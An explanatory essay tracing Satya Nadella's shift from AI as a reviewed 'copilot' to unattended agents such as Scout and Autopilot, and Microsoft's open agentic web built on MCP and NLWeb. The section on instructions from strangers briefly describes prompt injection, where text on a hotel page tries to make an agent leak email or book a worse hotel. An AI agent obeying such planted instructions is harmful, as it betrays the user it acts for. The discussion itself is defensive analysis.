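# Satya Nadella on AI as a copilot and the open agentic web

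## What did Nadella mean by calling AI a copilot?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, joined the company as an engineer in 1992 and became chief executive in 2014 (Colwell, *AI won't be humanity's 'co-pilot'*). By the time TIME interviewed him in May 2023, Microsoft had put at least $13 billion into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and was building OpenAI's models into its office software, including Word, Excel and Outlook. Nadella described this kind of AI as a copilot, an assistant that drafts while a person stays in charge. In May 2025 he added the "open agentic web", an internet where AI systems act for people and organisations. In June 2026 he announced a Copilot app that would include a function called Autopilot (Fortune, 2026).

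Microsoft turns Nadella's vocabulary into products, so "copilot" has two meanings. In lower case, a copilot is his idea of how a person and an AI system should share work, while Copilot with a capital letter is the brand on a family of Microsoft products. *Nadella Ignite Keynote Lays Out Copilot AI Vision with Partner Support* (Mackie, 2023) quotes him telling Microsoft's Ignite conference in November 2023, "We are the Copilot company." Two and a half years later, Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026) asked whether Copilot could put the company back on course.

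The underlying technology is the large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and then generates new text piece by piece, choosing each piece for how well it continues what came before. This basic procedure doesn't include looking up facts, so a model can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Researchers call such an error a hallucination. An agent is an AI system that takes on a task from a person and works through several steps to finish it, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. A "human in the loop" is a person who must review or approve the system's work at set points. The copilot of 2023 left every output on the user's screen for review, while an agent can take many steps between reviews.

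### From pair programmer to copilot for work

Nadella argued that humans and machines would work together, not against one another, well before he called AI a copilot. He made the case in "The Partnership of the Future", an essay published in Slate in the summer of 2016. ASU News' *In the news* (2016) summarised his proposal that human creativity and empathy, combined with AI's computing power, could take on poverty and disease, under a fuller set of rules for governing the technology. That August he told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that he came "from the point of view that it's augmentation", in O'Reilly's *Intelligent agents, augmented reality, and the future of productivity* (2016). In 2017, when his book *Hit Refresh* came out, he said in London that AI which empowered people at the start would make later AI more likely to do good, but he also warned of "unintended consequences", according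 to Microsoft's *AI must be built with empathy*.

This kind of partnership divides the work by talent but leaves open who makes the final decision, which the copilot metaphor settled.

The name came from GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code. On 29 June 2021, GitHub (2021) released a preview of GitHub Copilot, an "AI pair programmer" that suggested whole lines or functions as the user typed. Pair programming is an old practice in which two people work on the same code, one writing and the other commenting. With Copilot, the programmer could accept or ignore the software's suggestions.

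At Davos in January 2023, Nadella cited Andrej Karpathy, an AI developer whom he introduced as a founder of Tesla's autopilot group. Karpathy had written that GitHub Copilot was producing 80% of his code. Nadella thought the tool gave Karpathy leverage while leaving him in command: "He's still the pilot but he does have a co-pilot." In the same conversation, which Tobin published in *Davos 23* (2024), he said he liked the Copilot brand because it put the pilot in charge.

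On 16 March 2023 Microsoft extended the Copilot brand to office work with Microsoft 365 Copilot. In its announcement, Microsoft (2023) told users "you're always in control" and left them to decide what to "keep, modify or discard". It also conceded that the product would sometimes be "usefully wrong". Wright reported in *Microsoft Launches Copilot* (2023) that the launch demonstrations included deliberate mistakes to show that nobody should leave the software to finish a task unsupervised. Nadella said at the event that the new power brought "greater human responsibility".

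### Two meanings of "autopilot"

Throughout 2023 Nadella defined the copilot by its opposite, the autopilot, and he used that second word for two different things.

Microsoft's essay for the March launch described a move from "AI on autopilot" to "AI as copilot". "Autopilot" referred to the AI people already used, mostly without noticing it, such as software that personalises a news feed or finishes a line of email. Semuels (2023), in *Microsoft’s CEO Responds to Concerns About AI*, quoted Nadella making the same contrast on 9 May. Nadella explained it most fully in an interview with CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin that aired a week later, on 16 May 2023. Deer Park Tribune's *Microsoft CEO Nadella talks concerns around A.I* (2023) reported on it the next morning.

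Sorkin asked whether AI was moving too fast. Nadella answered that it was already everywhere, in every social media feed and in search, and that these systems were "black boxes," meaning users see the output but not how the software arrived at it. "I describe them as the autopilot era," he said, as quoted at length in Synthedia's *Satya Nadella Says We are Moving from the AI Autopilot to Copilot*. In the copilot era, humans would be in the loop, which he called "a design choice" in the interview excerpt in NBC Philadelphia's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Talks Concerns Around A.I*.

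By December, Nadella was using "autopilot" in a different sense. He told NPR, in Inskeep's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses the promise and potential perils of AI*, that Microsoft's "one big design decision" had been to conceive of the technology as a copilot, "not as an autopilot", so that "the human is in control". He now meant a product that Microsoft could have made from the same language models to do the work without a person in command, rather than news feeds.

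Whether Nadella later contradicted himself depends largely on which sense of "autopilot" one uses. If an autopilot is an unseen algorithm that ranks what people read, then an agent that a user knowingly sets to work overnight is not one, and the CNBC remarks are not evidence of a reversal. If an autopilot is any system that runs without a person in control, the same agent might count as one, and it would be the NPR remark that he contradicted. But in that remark he was describing a decision about the products of 2023, and he promised nothing about later ones.

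Nadella was also open to delegation at the time. In the same Davos answer that praised the copilot name, he described with evident delight a demonstration in India, where a farmer asked a bot how to get into a government programme. The bot pointed him to a web portal, but the farmer told it to apply for him, and by Nadella's account it did. He didn't mention anyone reviewing the application before it went in. Accusing him of outright reversal therefore seems too strong to me. It is fairer to complain that he used "copilot" for both assistance and delegation. On CNBC he went from black boxes to humans being "more in control" within a single answer, and a listener could easily have taken a comment about news feeds as an assurance about everything Microsoft would build next.

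Synthedia made a related objection on the day of the broadcast, arguing that chatbots are black boxes too. A person types a prompt and gets a result whose origins are as obscure as those of a YouTube search. The newsletter also pointed out that generative AI was already producing autopilots, such as customer-service bots meant to replace conversations with human staff, and guessed that these would be the more attractive business. It read Nadella's formula as an implicit argument against regulation, on the same day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that powerful models might need licences.

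The point about opacity is right, but the contrast still holds. A feed has already had its effect by the time the reader sees it, because it has left posts out, whereas a draft email has no effect until somebody sends it. The contrast is weaker when Copilot summarizes a long email thread. The software then selects what the reader sees, much as a feed does, and the reader can find out what it dropped only by reading the thread.

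### The first-draft argument

Nadella told NPR that language models make mistakes, so people should treat whatever a model generates, "whether it's a piece of code or a piece of text or an image", as a first draft. He argued that this puts people in control, because a person must check and correct the draft before it counts as finished.

Drafting an email was one of Microsoft's own examples at the launch. Suppose a supplier asks a manager for a delivery date, and the manager tells Copilot to draft a reply. The software gathers related messages and calendar entries, passes them to the language model with the request, and produces a polite reply confirming the 14th. But a colleague moved the delivery to the 21st three days ago. The arrangement works as Nadella says it should if the manager remembers the change and corrects the date before sending, but if she has forgotten or is rushing through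 her inbox, she sends the wrong date.

In both cases the Send button gave her the same power to stop the message, but not the knowledge or attention she needed to use that power well. The last step of the argument depends on her having both.

Mistakes in code are easier to catch than mistakes in prose, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it fails. Steve Inskeep, the NPR host, had asked Microsoft's Bing for facts about Nadella and got an answer that falsely credited him with a book of poems. When Inskeep raised the error with him, Nadella said that the system was "not a database" and that the remedy was to "teach humans to correct mistakes" while the technology improved.

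Those two remedies may work against each other, because people have less reason to check a tool that is seldom wrong. Colwell raised a further worry after hearing Nadella speak at Chatham House in London in January 2024. The AI that Nadella described there sounded far cleverer than its users, and Colwell wondered why it should keep serving them when it might become the pilot itself. The argument from error doesn't resolve this worry, because it gives people a reason to supervise AI only as long as they can catch its mistakes. Microsoft's launch text hints at a different reason, that the user is "the author" and the ideas are hers. That reason would still apply if the model never erred, though Nadella relied on it less when he explained the design to NPR.

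### Do people check the draft?

The best evidence on the checking step comes largely from Microsoft. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information in their jobs. All of them used generative AI at work at least once a week. Six of the paper's seven authors were at Microsoft Research, and the first was at Carnegie Mellon University. Each participant described three real tasks, which yielded 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically about it and rated, on five-point scales, their confidence in the AI's ability to do it, in their own ability to do it unaided, and in their ability to evaluate the result.

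They reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples, or 59%. In the study's regression model, which allows for differences between individuals, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting any critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69 on the log-odds scale). Confidence in one's own ability was associated with roughly 30% higher odds per point (a coefficient of 0.26), and confidence in evaluating the output was also associated with higher odds (0.31).

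The written answers suggest why some people didn't check AI output. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and had little left "to ponder over the result". A marketing worker left verification to another part of the team. Fifty-eight participants described trouble inspecting the output, often because they didn't know the subject, which is a problem for a product that Microsoft advertised as a way to "quickly master what you've yet to learn". Many others did check, including a nurse who compared a leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines and a lawyer who found that ChatGPT had made up law that supported his argument.

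The survey is limited evidence against Nadella. Its figures are people's own accounts of their thinking, and some participants confused less effort with less thought. It didn't measure how many errors got through. The sample leaned young and technically skilled, and the survey ran only in English. As Lee and colleagues state, the analysis does not establish causation. People may relax over the easy tasks that AI does well. Nearly all the participants used ChatGPT, while only 60 of the 319 used Copilot inside Microsoft's office products, so the survey is more relevant to the habit of reviewing AI output than to Microsoft's design for it. The 59% rate also doesn't measure failure, since someone who skips critical thinking over a picture for a slide has probably lost nothing.

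Still, the pattern counts against the first-draft argument, which depends on people continuing to check as their trust grows. Lee and colleagues also cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 warning that automating routine work deprives people of the practice they need to handle exceptions. For example, a manager who has approved a hundred correct replies without checking them is poorly prepared to catch one with the wrong date.

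Software can prompt people to check the AI's work. Microsoft's 2023 launch text already promised links to sources and reminders to review and fact-check. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested stronger measures. Making users wait before they saw the AI's answer, or having them interact with it, reduced their acceptance of wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. Lee and colleagues suggest tools that signal when an output is unreliable, or that interrupt a user who seems likely to skip a needed check. Microsoft's *The Future of AI in Knowledge Work* presents three prototypes that are likewise meant to support people's thinking.

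I expect such features would help, but they take time, and Copilot was sold as a way to save time. In the launch text, Microsoft promised an inbox cleared "in minutes, not hours". Every pause that makes the manager look again at the 14th uses up some of the time saved, and the sales representative with a quota has the strongest reason to switch the pauses off.

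## How did the copilot become an agent that works unattended?

By February 2025, Nadella was describing an arrangement in which people would check far fewer of the drafts AI wrote for them. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his inbox was full in the mornings and that he couldn't wait for Copilot agents to fill in his replies so that he could "start reviewing and sending". He would still review each draft, as with the copilot of 2023. But he already used at least ten agents for different tasks and expected to work with "millions", and nobody can read everything that millions of agents produce. He therefore imagined a second inbox, where agents would raise exceptions, post notifications and ask for instructions. He called the software for running it the "agent manager" and said it would have to be smarter than a chat window.

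### The inbox of exceptions

Managers of people often work this way. A sales director doesn't read every order, but she hears about the ones that go wrong. This saves her attention only if few cases reach her. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Nadella spoke of "a thousand autonomous agents" working around the clock. If each finished one piece of work an hour, together they would finish 24,000 a day. If they flagged one in a hundred and each flag took two minutes to settle, the person in charge would spend eight hours a day on exceptions. The agents would have to flag fewer cases to make the job manageable, and more of their work would then take effect without anyone reviewing it.

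An agent can also report only the problems it detects. Take the manager whose supplier wants a delivery date. If the agent has missed her colleague's message about the 21st, it has nothing to flag, so it confirms the 14th and marks the exchange as done. In 2023 she would at least have had the draft on her screen. But an agent that reads her team's messages all day may well catch a change that she would have missed in a hurry. Nobody can say which happens more often without measuring it. The survey by Lee and colleagues doesn't help much, because its respondents were describing outputs they had in front of them.

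To explain what would be left for people to do, Nadella said, "Don't conflate knowledge worker with knowledge work." Agents could take over today's knowledge work while the knowledge worker moved on to a harder task. In his example, an agent sorts his email and comes back with the three drafts that most need his review.

Patel asked whether AI would eventually do that second task too. Nadella conceded that it might, but said that by then "there will be a third thing". Patel pointed out that horses are still better than cars on some terrain, but people no longer employ millions of them. Nadella replied that societies had valued this narrow kind of cognitive labour for only about 200 years, and he saw no reason why people couldn't live alongside "powerful cognitive machines" and keep their agency.

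History gives Nadella some support. He recalled how a multinational prepared its sales forecasts before email and spreadsheets, by sending faxes around and having someone copy the numbers into a memo. Spreadsheets ended that routine, and people went on forecasting. But a spreadsheet couldn't learn the work its users moved on to, and Patel worries that AI can. Nadella's reply works only if new tasks keep appearing and people remain better or cheaper at them than the next model, and he argued only for the first condition. Elsewhere in the interview he nearly gave up the second, saying that labour now considered high-value "may be a commodity" and that societies may come to value other kinds, such as physical therapy. Analysts who retrained as physical therapists would still have work, but they wouldn't be managing agents.

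The agent manager's inbox could also be automated. Nadella asked Patel, "Who said my life's goal is to triage my email?" Triaging messages from agents isn't obviously more worthwhile than triaging email, or harder for another agent to do.

### The coding agent and its branch

Programmers got the first widely visible version of this arrangement. In May 2025, at Microsoft's Build developer conference, Nadella presented a coding agent for GitHub Copilot. He said Copilot had gone from being a pair programmer, as it was in 2021, to a "peer programmer".

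A developer starts by writing an issue, GitHub's term for a description of a bug or a wanted feature, and assigns it to Copilot as she might to a colleague. The agent starts a temporary computing environment on GitHub's servers, copies the project into it and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where edits don't affect the main one. It reads the code, changes files and runs tests. It saves its progress to a draft pull request, a proposal to merge the branch's changes into the main code, and keeps a log of its steps. When it finishes, it requests a review. The developer reads the changes and comments on them, and the agent revises its work. GitHub allowed the agent to write only to branches it had created. If a project required approval before a merge, the developer who had assigned the task couldn't give it herself.

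Nadella has called this way of working "macro delegation and micro steering". Macro delegation means the person hands over a whole task, such as fixing a bug, where she used to ask for the next line of code. Micro steering means she then makes small corrections to the agent's work, such as commenting that an error message should be clearer. She still sees the result before it takes effect, though not each step that led to it.

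The branch makes that last part possible. The agent can work for an hour or a night, and its mistakes do no harm because nothing reaches the main code until someone merges it. Most office work has no equivalent. A report can wait in a folder for approval, but an email to a customer or a meeting invitation to forty colleagues takes effect once it is sent. Anyone who uses an agent this way for office work has to build a substitute for the branch, such as a queue that holds outgoing messages, or work without one.

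Even in programming, software has since taken over some of the reviewing. Nadella told Stratechery that his favourite feature in GitHub Copilot was "rubber duck", which let him use one AI model to check the others. This is useful because a second model may catch what the first one missed. It is also an example of what Patel had asked about sixteen months earlier, because checking an agent's work was the higher task that people were supposed to move to.

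### Scout and the Autopilots

On 2 June 2026, at the next Build, Microsoft announced Scout, an agent that does office work unattended. 404 Media's *Microsoft Wants to Make People Addicted to Scout, Its New AI Assistant* quotes the company's description of it as an "always-on personal agent". Scout runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that went viral early in 2026 and lets people create agents that send emails, edit calendars and publish blog posts for them. The copilot of 2023 waited for a request. According to Barry's *Satya Nadella Called OpenClaw a 'Virus,'* Scout acts without a prompt across Teams, Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's programs for meetings, mail and files. In the conference's opening keynote, transcribed in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the PC had become "a tool that's used autonomously by an AI assistant".

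Microsoft already called this kind of agent an "autopilot". Its notice for a podcast that Nadella recorded after the keynote, *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special*, lists "the value of long-running 'autopilots' like Scout" among his topics.

In March 2026 Nadella was still wary of the underlying software, telling a Morgan Stanley audience that OpenClaw was innovative but that he couldn't launch it within Microsoft. Barry calls what followed a three-month reversal, which may be too harsh. Nadella described the autopilots to Stratechery as "enterprise-grade OpenClaws", so he may have objected in March to the lack of company controls, and a version with those controls would answer that objection. Still, three months is a short time to add them to software that can read and send a company's mail.

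On 25 September Microsoft presented a redesigned Copilot app that put chat, Cowork, a coding tool and Autopilot in one place. Cowork is an agent that takes on a whole workflow for the user. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) describes how Autopilot goes further, with the user giving the agent a name, a role and a goal and then leaving it to work. The agent can write project updates, track decisions and deadlines, gather material for meetings, remind colleagues when their commitments fall due and contact partners.

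These jobs carry different risks. When Autopilot gathers material for a meeting, the result goes to the user, who can ignore it, so the agent is still acting as a copilot. When it reminds a colleague or writes to a partner, somebody else receives the output. If the agent holds such messages until the user approves them, they are like code changes on a branch, and the first-draft argument still holds. If it sends them by itself, the user learns of a mistake when the partner replies. The approval settings for outgoing messages therefore matter more to Nadella's promise of control than how long the agent runs.

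In Microsoft's November announcement, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, Spataro (2026) describes one point at which the user gives consent. A routing function called Auto may suggest moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, and Copilot transfers the task if the user agrees. The user approves the delegation before there is any work to inspect. In the GitHub workflow, a person also reviewed the finished code before the merge.

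Microsoft has released Autopilot, the part that works unattended, last and most cautiously. It was due to enter a private preview at the end of September, according to *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026), and Herrera adds that a broad release would depend on how testers rated the new tools. At the Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft made the combined Chat and Cowork generally available, while Autopilot only began to reach customers in Frontier, the company's early-access programme. So in early December 2026, most Copilot customers still use tools that start when a person asks for something.

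### Has Nadella reversed himself?

Nadella sees a single line of development. He told Stratechery that Microsoft had first built a chat interface for Copilot, then Cowork, and was now building autopilots, and he called these "different form factors of agents". In hardware, a form factor is the size and shape of a device, so a laptop and a desktop computer have different form factors but can run the same programs. On this view, a person states a goal and a model works towards it in all three products, and the main change is how long the model works before the person is involved again.

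The record partly supports Nadella. GitHub Copilot moved gradually from completing lines to answering questions to carrying out tasks. He described the agent manager in public well over a year before Scout, and in 2023 he was delighted by an Indian farmer whose bot filed an application on his behalf. The word "autopilot" also supports his case better than his own use of it in 2023 suggested, because an aircraft's autopilot holds a course that the pilots have chosen, and the pilots stay on the flight deck and in command.

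But a form factor describes how a product looks to its user, not when the user sees its output. She sees a chat draft before anything happens, and she sees the coding agent's work before the merge. An always-on agent that writes to other people may show her its output only afterwards. That difference is central to the first-draft argument, which Nadella used in 2023 to explain to NPR why Microsoft had built a copilot and not an autopilot. Models still make mistakes, and a partner may now read one before the user can correct it.

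Microsoft's vocabulary has moved in the same direction. In 2025 Nadella distinguished the worker, who was human, from the work, which agents did. By September 2026 Annie Pearl, a corporate vice president who works on Copilot, was describing the agent to Herrera as "your kind of digital worker". A customer who has heard "copilot" for three years will take the product name "Autopilot" to mean that the software now does the work itself, though the name is limited evidence because marketing departments pick names for many reasons.

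The charge that Nadella reversed himself is accurate for one part of his 2023 position. He argued that people would stay in control because someone would check the AI's output before it took effect. A product that can act unattended lacks that safeguard unless it stops for approval before its work reaches other people. His broader claim, which he still makes, is that people should set the goals and AI should extend what they can do. Unattended agents are consistent with that claim, but it is a much easier standard to meet. Someone who sets a goal on Monday and doesn't check on the agent until Friday meets it, though few people would say she was in control in between.

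### What Microsoft gains from unattended agents

Competition partly explains the change. GitHub Copilot had an early lead in AI coding, but Microsoft lost ground when, as Nadella told Stratechery, "Anthropic showed up with a model." Cursor, a rival code editor, had done well with the earlier style of assistance, but Nadella thought the decisive change was the agent loop, in which a model acts, looks at the result and acts again until it has finished the task. He also wished Microsoft had better anticipated how much work coding agents would bring to GitHub, where users were complaining about reliability. Competition then spread to office software. OpenAI released its own all-in-one app in July 2026, and Herrera presents the new Copilot as a defence of Microsoft's lucrative productivity business against OpenAI and Anthropic.

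Competition probably explains how quickly Microsoft moved to agents better than why it did, because Nadella had another reason to want them. A company buys Copilot licences for its employees, so its headcount limits how many it needs, but that limit doesn't apply to agents. Nadella told Patel in 2025 that agents would multiply the demand for computing, with "one human invoking programs that invoke lots more programs". Microsoft would benefit because it rents out computing through its cloud business, Azure.

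In 2026 Microsoft's pricing began to reflect this idea. Nadella told Stratechery that he was "100%" sure the future lay in charging both per user and by usage. He explained that for more than a decade Microsoft had added functions to its office suite without raising prices, because more efficient software and hardware absorbed the expense, but agents that query company data day and night cost real money every time they run. Microsoft would, in effect, charge for the agent as well as the employee. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Autopilot as an always-on agent that Microsoft bills by usage. Millward reported that Microsoft planned to turn on usage-based billing by default for eligible services from 2 November for small and medium-sized businesses on Copilot Business licences.

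This way of charging gives Microsoft a reason to limit approval steps, since an agent that is waiting for a person uses little computing. Customers push back on cost, as Nadella expects. He told Stratechery that no customer would keep paying for usage that created no value, and he cited a demonstration for the food company Land O'Lakes in which a model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) delivered the same outcome as one with 500 billion. He also promotes Windows PCs that run agents locally, where usage isn't metered. All of this restrains waste but doesn't restore human review, because a cheap, efficient agent can still send messages that nobody has read.

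Microsoft's motives came into public question in the week Scout launched. 404 Media had seen an internal plan titled "ClawPilot: Overview and Plan with Project Lobster", and the first of its three phases was "Make people addicted." The Decoder's *Satya Nadella publicly torches a VP's plan to make Microsoft's AI agent* attributes the memo to Omar Shahine, a corporate vice president, and says the later phases led to a platform for agents. Nadella disowned the plan in a message to about 50 senior engineers. Battelle Media's *Should AI Be Addictive?* (2026) quotes him as saying that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that Microsoft was "doing the exact opposite". He added that whoever was writing and leaking "this nonsense" might want to work elsewhere.

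Nadella's denial is plain, and he addressed it to people who could act on it. Product teams also use "addicted" loosely for anything popular, so the phrase in the plan may have meant only an app that people open every day. But Nadella was answering a question about intentions, and people can come to depend on an agent without anyone intending it. A manager whose Autopilot has tracked her team's deadlines for a year may no longer know them herself, even if she doesn't enjoy using it. Microsoft could make the denial more credible by publishing how it judges Scout's success. A target for work that users didn't have to correct would fit Nadella's account better than a target for daily use, which would fit the plan he disowned.

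## What is the open agentic web?

The open agentic web is Microsoft's plan for letting AI agents work with websites and software that other companies run. Scout does most of its work inside Microsoft's own programs, but an agent that books a hotel or orders spare parts has to work outside them. On 19 May 2025, as the Build conference opened in Seattle, Microsoft defined the open agentic web as an internet in which AI agents "make decisions and perform tasks on behalf of users or organizations", which gave software a larger role than it had as a copilot in 2023.

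In that morning's keynote, Nadella compared the moment to the arrival of Win32 (the interface through which programs use Windows) in 1991, the web in 1996, and cloud and mobile computing in 2008. According to a Chinese transcript in Roger's Note, he argued that the industry was moving from a few applications with vertically integrated stacks to a platform open to every developer. In a vertically integrated stack, one company supplies the model, the app and the connections to everything else, so a chatbot's maker decides which airlines it can book. On an open platform, any agent could book flights with any airline that wanted the business.

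Nadella also saw the open agentic web as a challenge to aggregators, businesses such as search engines and app stores that gather so many users that suppliers have to reach those users on the aggregator's terms. "The last 10, 15 years, I know, have always been about aggregator power," he said in the edited version of the speech in CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025), and he expected "something big" to shift.

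Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, presented the design. He defined an agent as something a human can delegate a task to, and said the tasks were growing more complex. Arguing for openness, he told reporters the night before that if early browser makers had been able to control the whole web, we would have a "less interesting version of the web". GeekWire (2025) noted that Microsoft had drawn antitrust scrutiny in the 1990s for building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows.

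### From the agent down to the website

Scott's design has agents at the top, a runtime and a set of protocols in the middle, and the world's websites and services at the bottom.

The runtime is the software that keeps an agent working. It includes the model that reasons about the next step, a memory, and a record of permissions (entitlements). Memory was a weak point in 2025. Scott told Dan Shipper of the online publication Every that agents were "a little bit transactional", meaning they kept track of one task and then often started from scratch on the next. This limits what people can delegate, since they have to explain their preferences every time.

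The layer below the runtime is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic developed and released as open source. The owner of a data source or tool puts a small program, an MCP server, in front of it. When an agent's software connects, the server returns a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the agent's software sends the request, and the server returns the result. A shared format reduces the work of connecting 20 agents to 500 services from as many as 10,000 separate connectors to 20 clients and 500 servers.

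Nadella was most excited about what this could do inside companies. With every business application available as an MCP server, he said, developers could start on "the next level of automation". His example was a new employee's first week, which involves facilities, finance and legal staff, each with their own software.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects an agent to another agent rather than to a tool. A tool does what the request specifies, whereas another agent may ask questions, make a counter-offer or work on the task for hours. Microsoft supported both A2A and MCP, but in the keynote Scott chose MCP as the standard for traffic between agents as well, so the two protocols' roles overlapped more than their design suggested.

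Scott likened MCP to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages between a site and a browser, whatever the pages contain. To be useful, the web also needed HTML, the language pages are written in, and Microsoft proposed NLWeb as the equivalent of HTML. R.V. Guha, who created the RSS and Schema.org standards, conceived NLWeb. Many sites already publish their contents in these formats so that search engines can identify details such as a recipe's cooking time and author. According to Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb*, the software combines this data with a language model so that people and agents can query the site in ordinary language.

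The site's owner loads the data into a vector database. For each item, a model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that items about similar things have similar numbers. The model also computes an embedding for each question, and the database returns the items with the closest embeddings. A search for "somewhere quiet" can find a hotel whose description mentions only a garden at the end of a lane. Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so an agent needs no special connector for it.

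### One booking, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book four nights in January at a hotel in Queenstown, New Zealand, with free parking, for less than $200 a night. The agent adds from its memory that she sleeps badly near traffic. Its model divides the task into searching, comparing and booking.

The agent connects to a travel site over MCP and sends the request as a question. The site's NLWeb software finds the closest listings, a language model checks them against the question, and the agent receives a set of records with separate fields for the name, price, address and parking. The agent can then sort the records by price, which is harder with a page designed for people. It queries two more sites in the same way, drops the hotels that cost too much and shows the traveller the best match, with the total price and the cancellation terms. If she agrees, the agent calls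 a booking tool, which the site has to offer separately because NLWeb only provides the answers.

The design doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop to ask her. Scott described to Every an agent that works out which systems it needs to access, then asks its user and the systems' administrators for permission. Similarly, in a demonstration of MCP in Windows, agents had no access to applications by default, and Copilot asked for consent before connecting to each server. As with the hand-over to Cowork, the user consents before there is anything to inspect, and an agent with permission to book can still book the wrong hotel.

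Microsoft's travel demonstration shows how that might happen. A presenter asked an agent where to ski in New Zealand in about eight months, and it failed to work out that this meant January, the middle of the southern summer. It got the season right after she connected it to Bing search, and she then had it book flights. If she had connected the booking system first, checking what the agent was allowed to access would not have caught the mistake. Reviewing the itinerary before buying might have, just as reviewing an AI's first draft can catch its errors.

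### What is open and what isn't

Anyone can write software for MCP or A2A without Microsoft's permission. A site can run NLWeb with any major model, on any major operating system, without renting anything from Microsoft. Sites also decide whether agents may use their content, and the short NLWeb announcement uses the phrase "if they choose" twice.

Microsoft kept ownership of the layers around the protocols. It runs the Azure cloud, where it wants developers to build their agents, and Entra, the directory where companies register them. It also runs the Agent Store, which Nadella promoted as a way to reach hundreds of millions of users through Copilot and Teams. Windows has a built-in registry of MCP servers that Microsoft has vetted. There are good security reasons for vetting. Microsoft also contributed a registry design that anyone can use to run their own list, though most people will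 probably keep the one that comes with their computer.

A store that decides which agents appear in Teams is a middle layer between developers and users, which doesn't fit well with what Scott told Every. He was excited that developers could build things without "complicated gatekeeping things" between them and their users, and complained that some of the middle layers of recent years added little value.

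Microsoft has a commercial interest in the open agentic web. Scott acknowledged part of it, saying that Microsoft's own agents need access to other companies' systems to be useful and that Microsoft has sold platforms for 50 years. Microsoft also has no phone platform and is a distant second to Google in search, so it loses little if aggregators weaken. An agent that queries thirty sites where a person would have opened three uses more of the computing that Microsoft rents out. Free protocols also make the services Microsoft sells around them more valuable.

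Shared standards can still limit Microsoft's power. A company that makes its stock records available through an MCP server can switch from Copilot to a rival agent without rebuilding the connection, so Microsoft has to keep Copilot's price and quality competitive. Microsoft's history shows that this can work. It once dominated the browser market but lost that position on a web whose basic formats it didn't own, and its Edge browser is now built on Google's open-source Chromium.

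But the same history is a reason to doubt Nadella's hope of ending aggregator power. HTTP and HTML were open, and Google still became an aggregator on top of them because people started their searches there. If people start with an agent instead, whoever decides which sites it consults will hold similar power. Nadella's answer was that NLWeb "democratizes the aggregation of this intelligence for any developer". A newcomer could compete by querying sites directly instead of copying and indexing the web. That lowers the cost of building a rival agent, but it doesn't give people a reason to try one.

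### Who pays for a site that only agents read?

The day after the keynote, TBPN Digest's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) pointed out that if agents become the main readers of the web, sites that depend on advertising lose the human attention they sell.

How much a site loses when agents visit in place of people depends on what it sells. Tripadvisor, Shopify and Eventbrite were among NLWeb's first partners, and they can profit from an agent's visit if it ends in a booking, an order or a ticket sale. The publishers of Allrecipes and Delish were also early partners. When an agent gets a recipe from one of their sites, the cook never sees the ads beside it, and the publisher still pays for the computing used to answer the request.

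Microsoft replies that NLWeb lets people converse with the site itself, which gives them a reason to visit, and that publishers can take part "on their terms". Scott went further, telling Every that the incentives had to work for everyone, including the sites' business models. In 2025 this was still mostly an aim, since the NLWeb announcement included no way for publishers to charge agents for answers. Publishers also lose more by staying out as more people use agents. A recipe site that refuses agents keeps its advertisements but doesn't appear in their answers, and a small site may be unable to afford either choice.

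### Instructions from strangers

A language model receives both its user's request and the content of a web page as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish which parts are instructions to follow. On an open web, many people, such as hotel owners and reviewers, can write on pages that an agent reads, and any of them can try to steer it.

On the day of the keynote, Shipper raised a version of this with Scott, pointing out that MCP had no equivalent of the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops code from one site from reading another site's data. Scott answered, "I don't know that I know what exactly the right security model is." He thought MCP was simple enough for its community to add one, and he wanted agents to have identities and narrow permissions. He rejected the idea that openness must mean less security.

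Narrow permissions reduce the harm. An agent that can read hotel listings but not email can't leak a traveller's email, even if a listing contains instructions to do so. Narrow permissions don't help when the harmful act is one the agent is allowed to perform, such as booking a worse hotel.

Scott also imagined agents that would guard their users, and gave an example from that morning. He had received a burst of messages about changes to the security settings on his wife's account, so he texted her to ask whether she was making them. He avoided email because an intruder might have been reading it. His check worked because the text message didn't pass through the suspect account. A guardian agent would also need to be independent of what it checks. If it judges a web page by reading it, the same words could mislead both it and the agent it protects.

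### How well do agents shop?

Even an honest market with no hostile text may serve people badly if their agents are poor buyers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this by building a simulated market in which Assistant agents shop for customers and Service agents sell for competing businesses. They expected such markets to bring benefits because businesses rarely list every variation of their products online. A person would have to phone around to learn what is available, while agents can ask one another with little effort.

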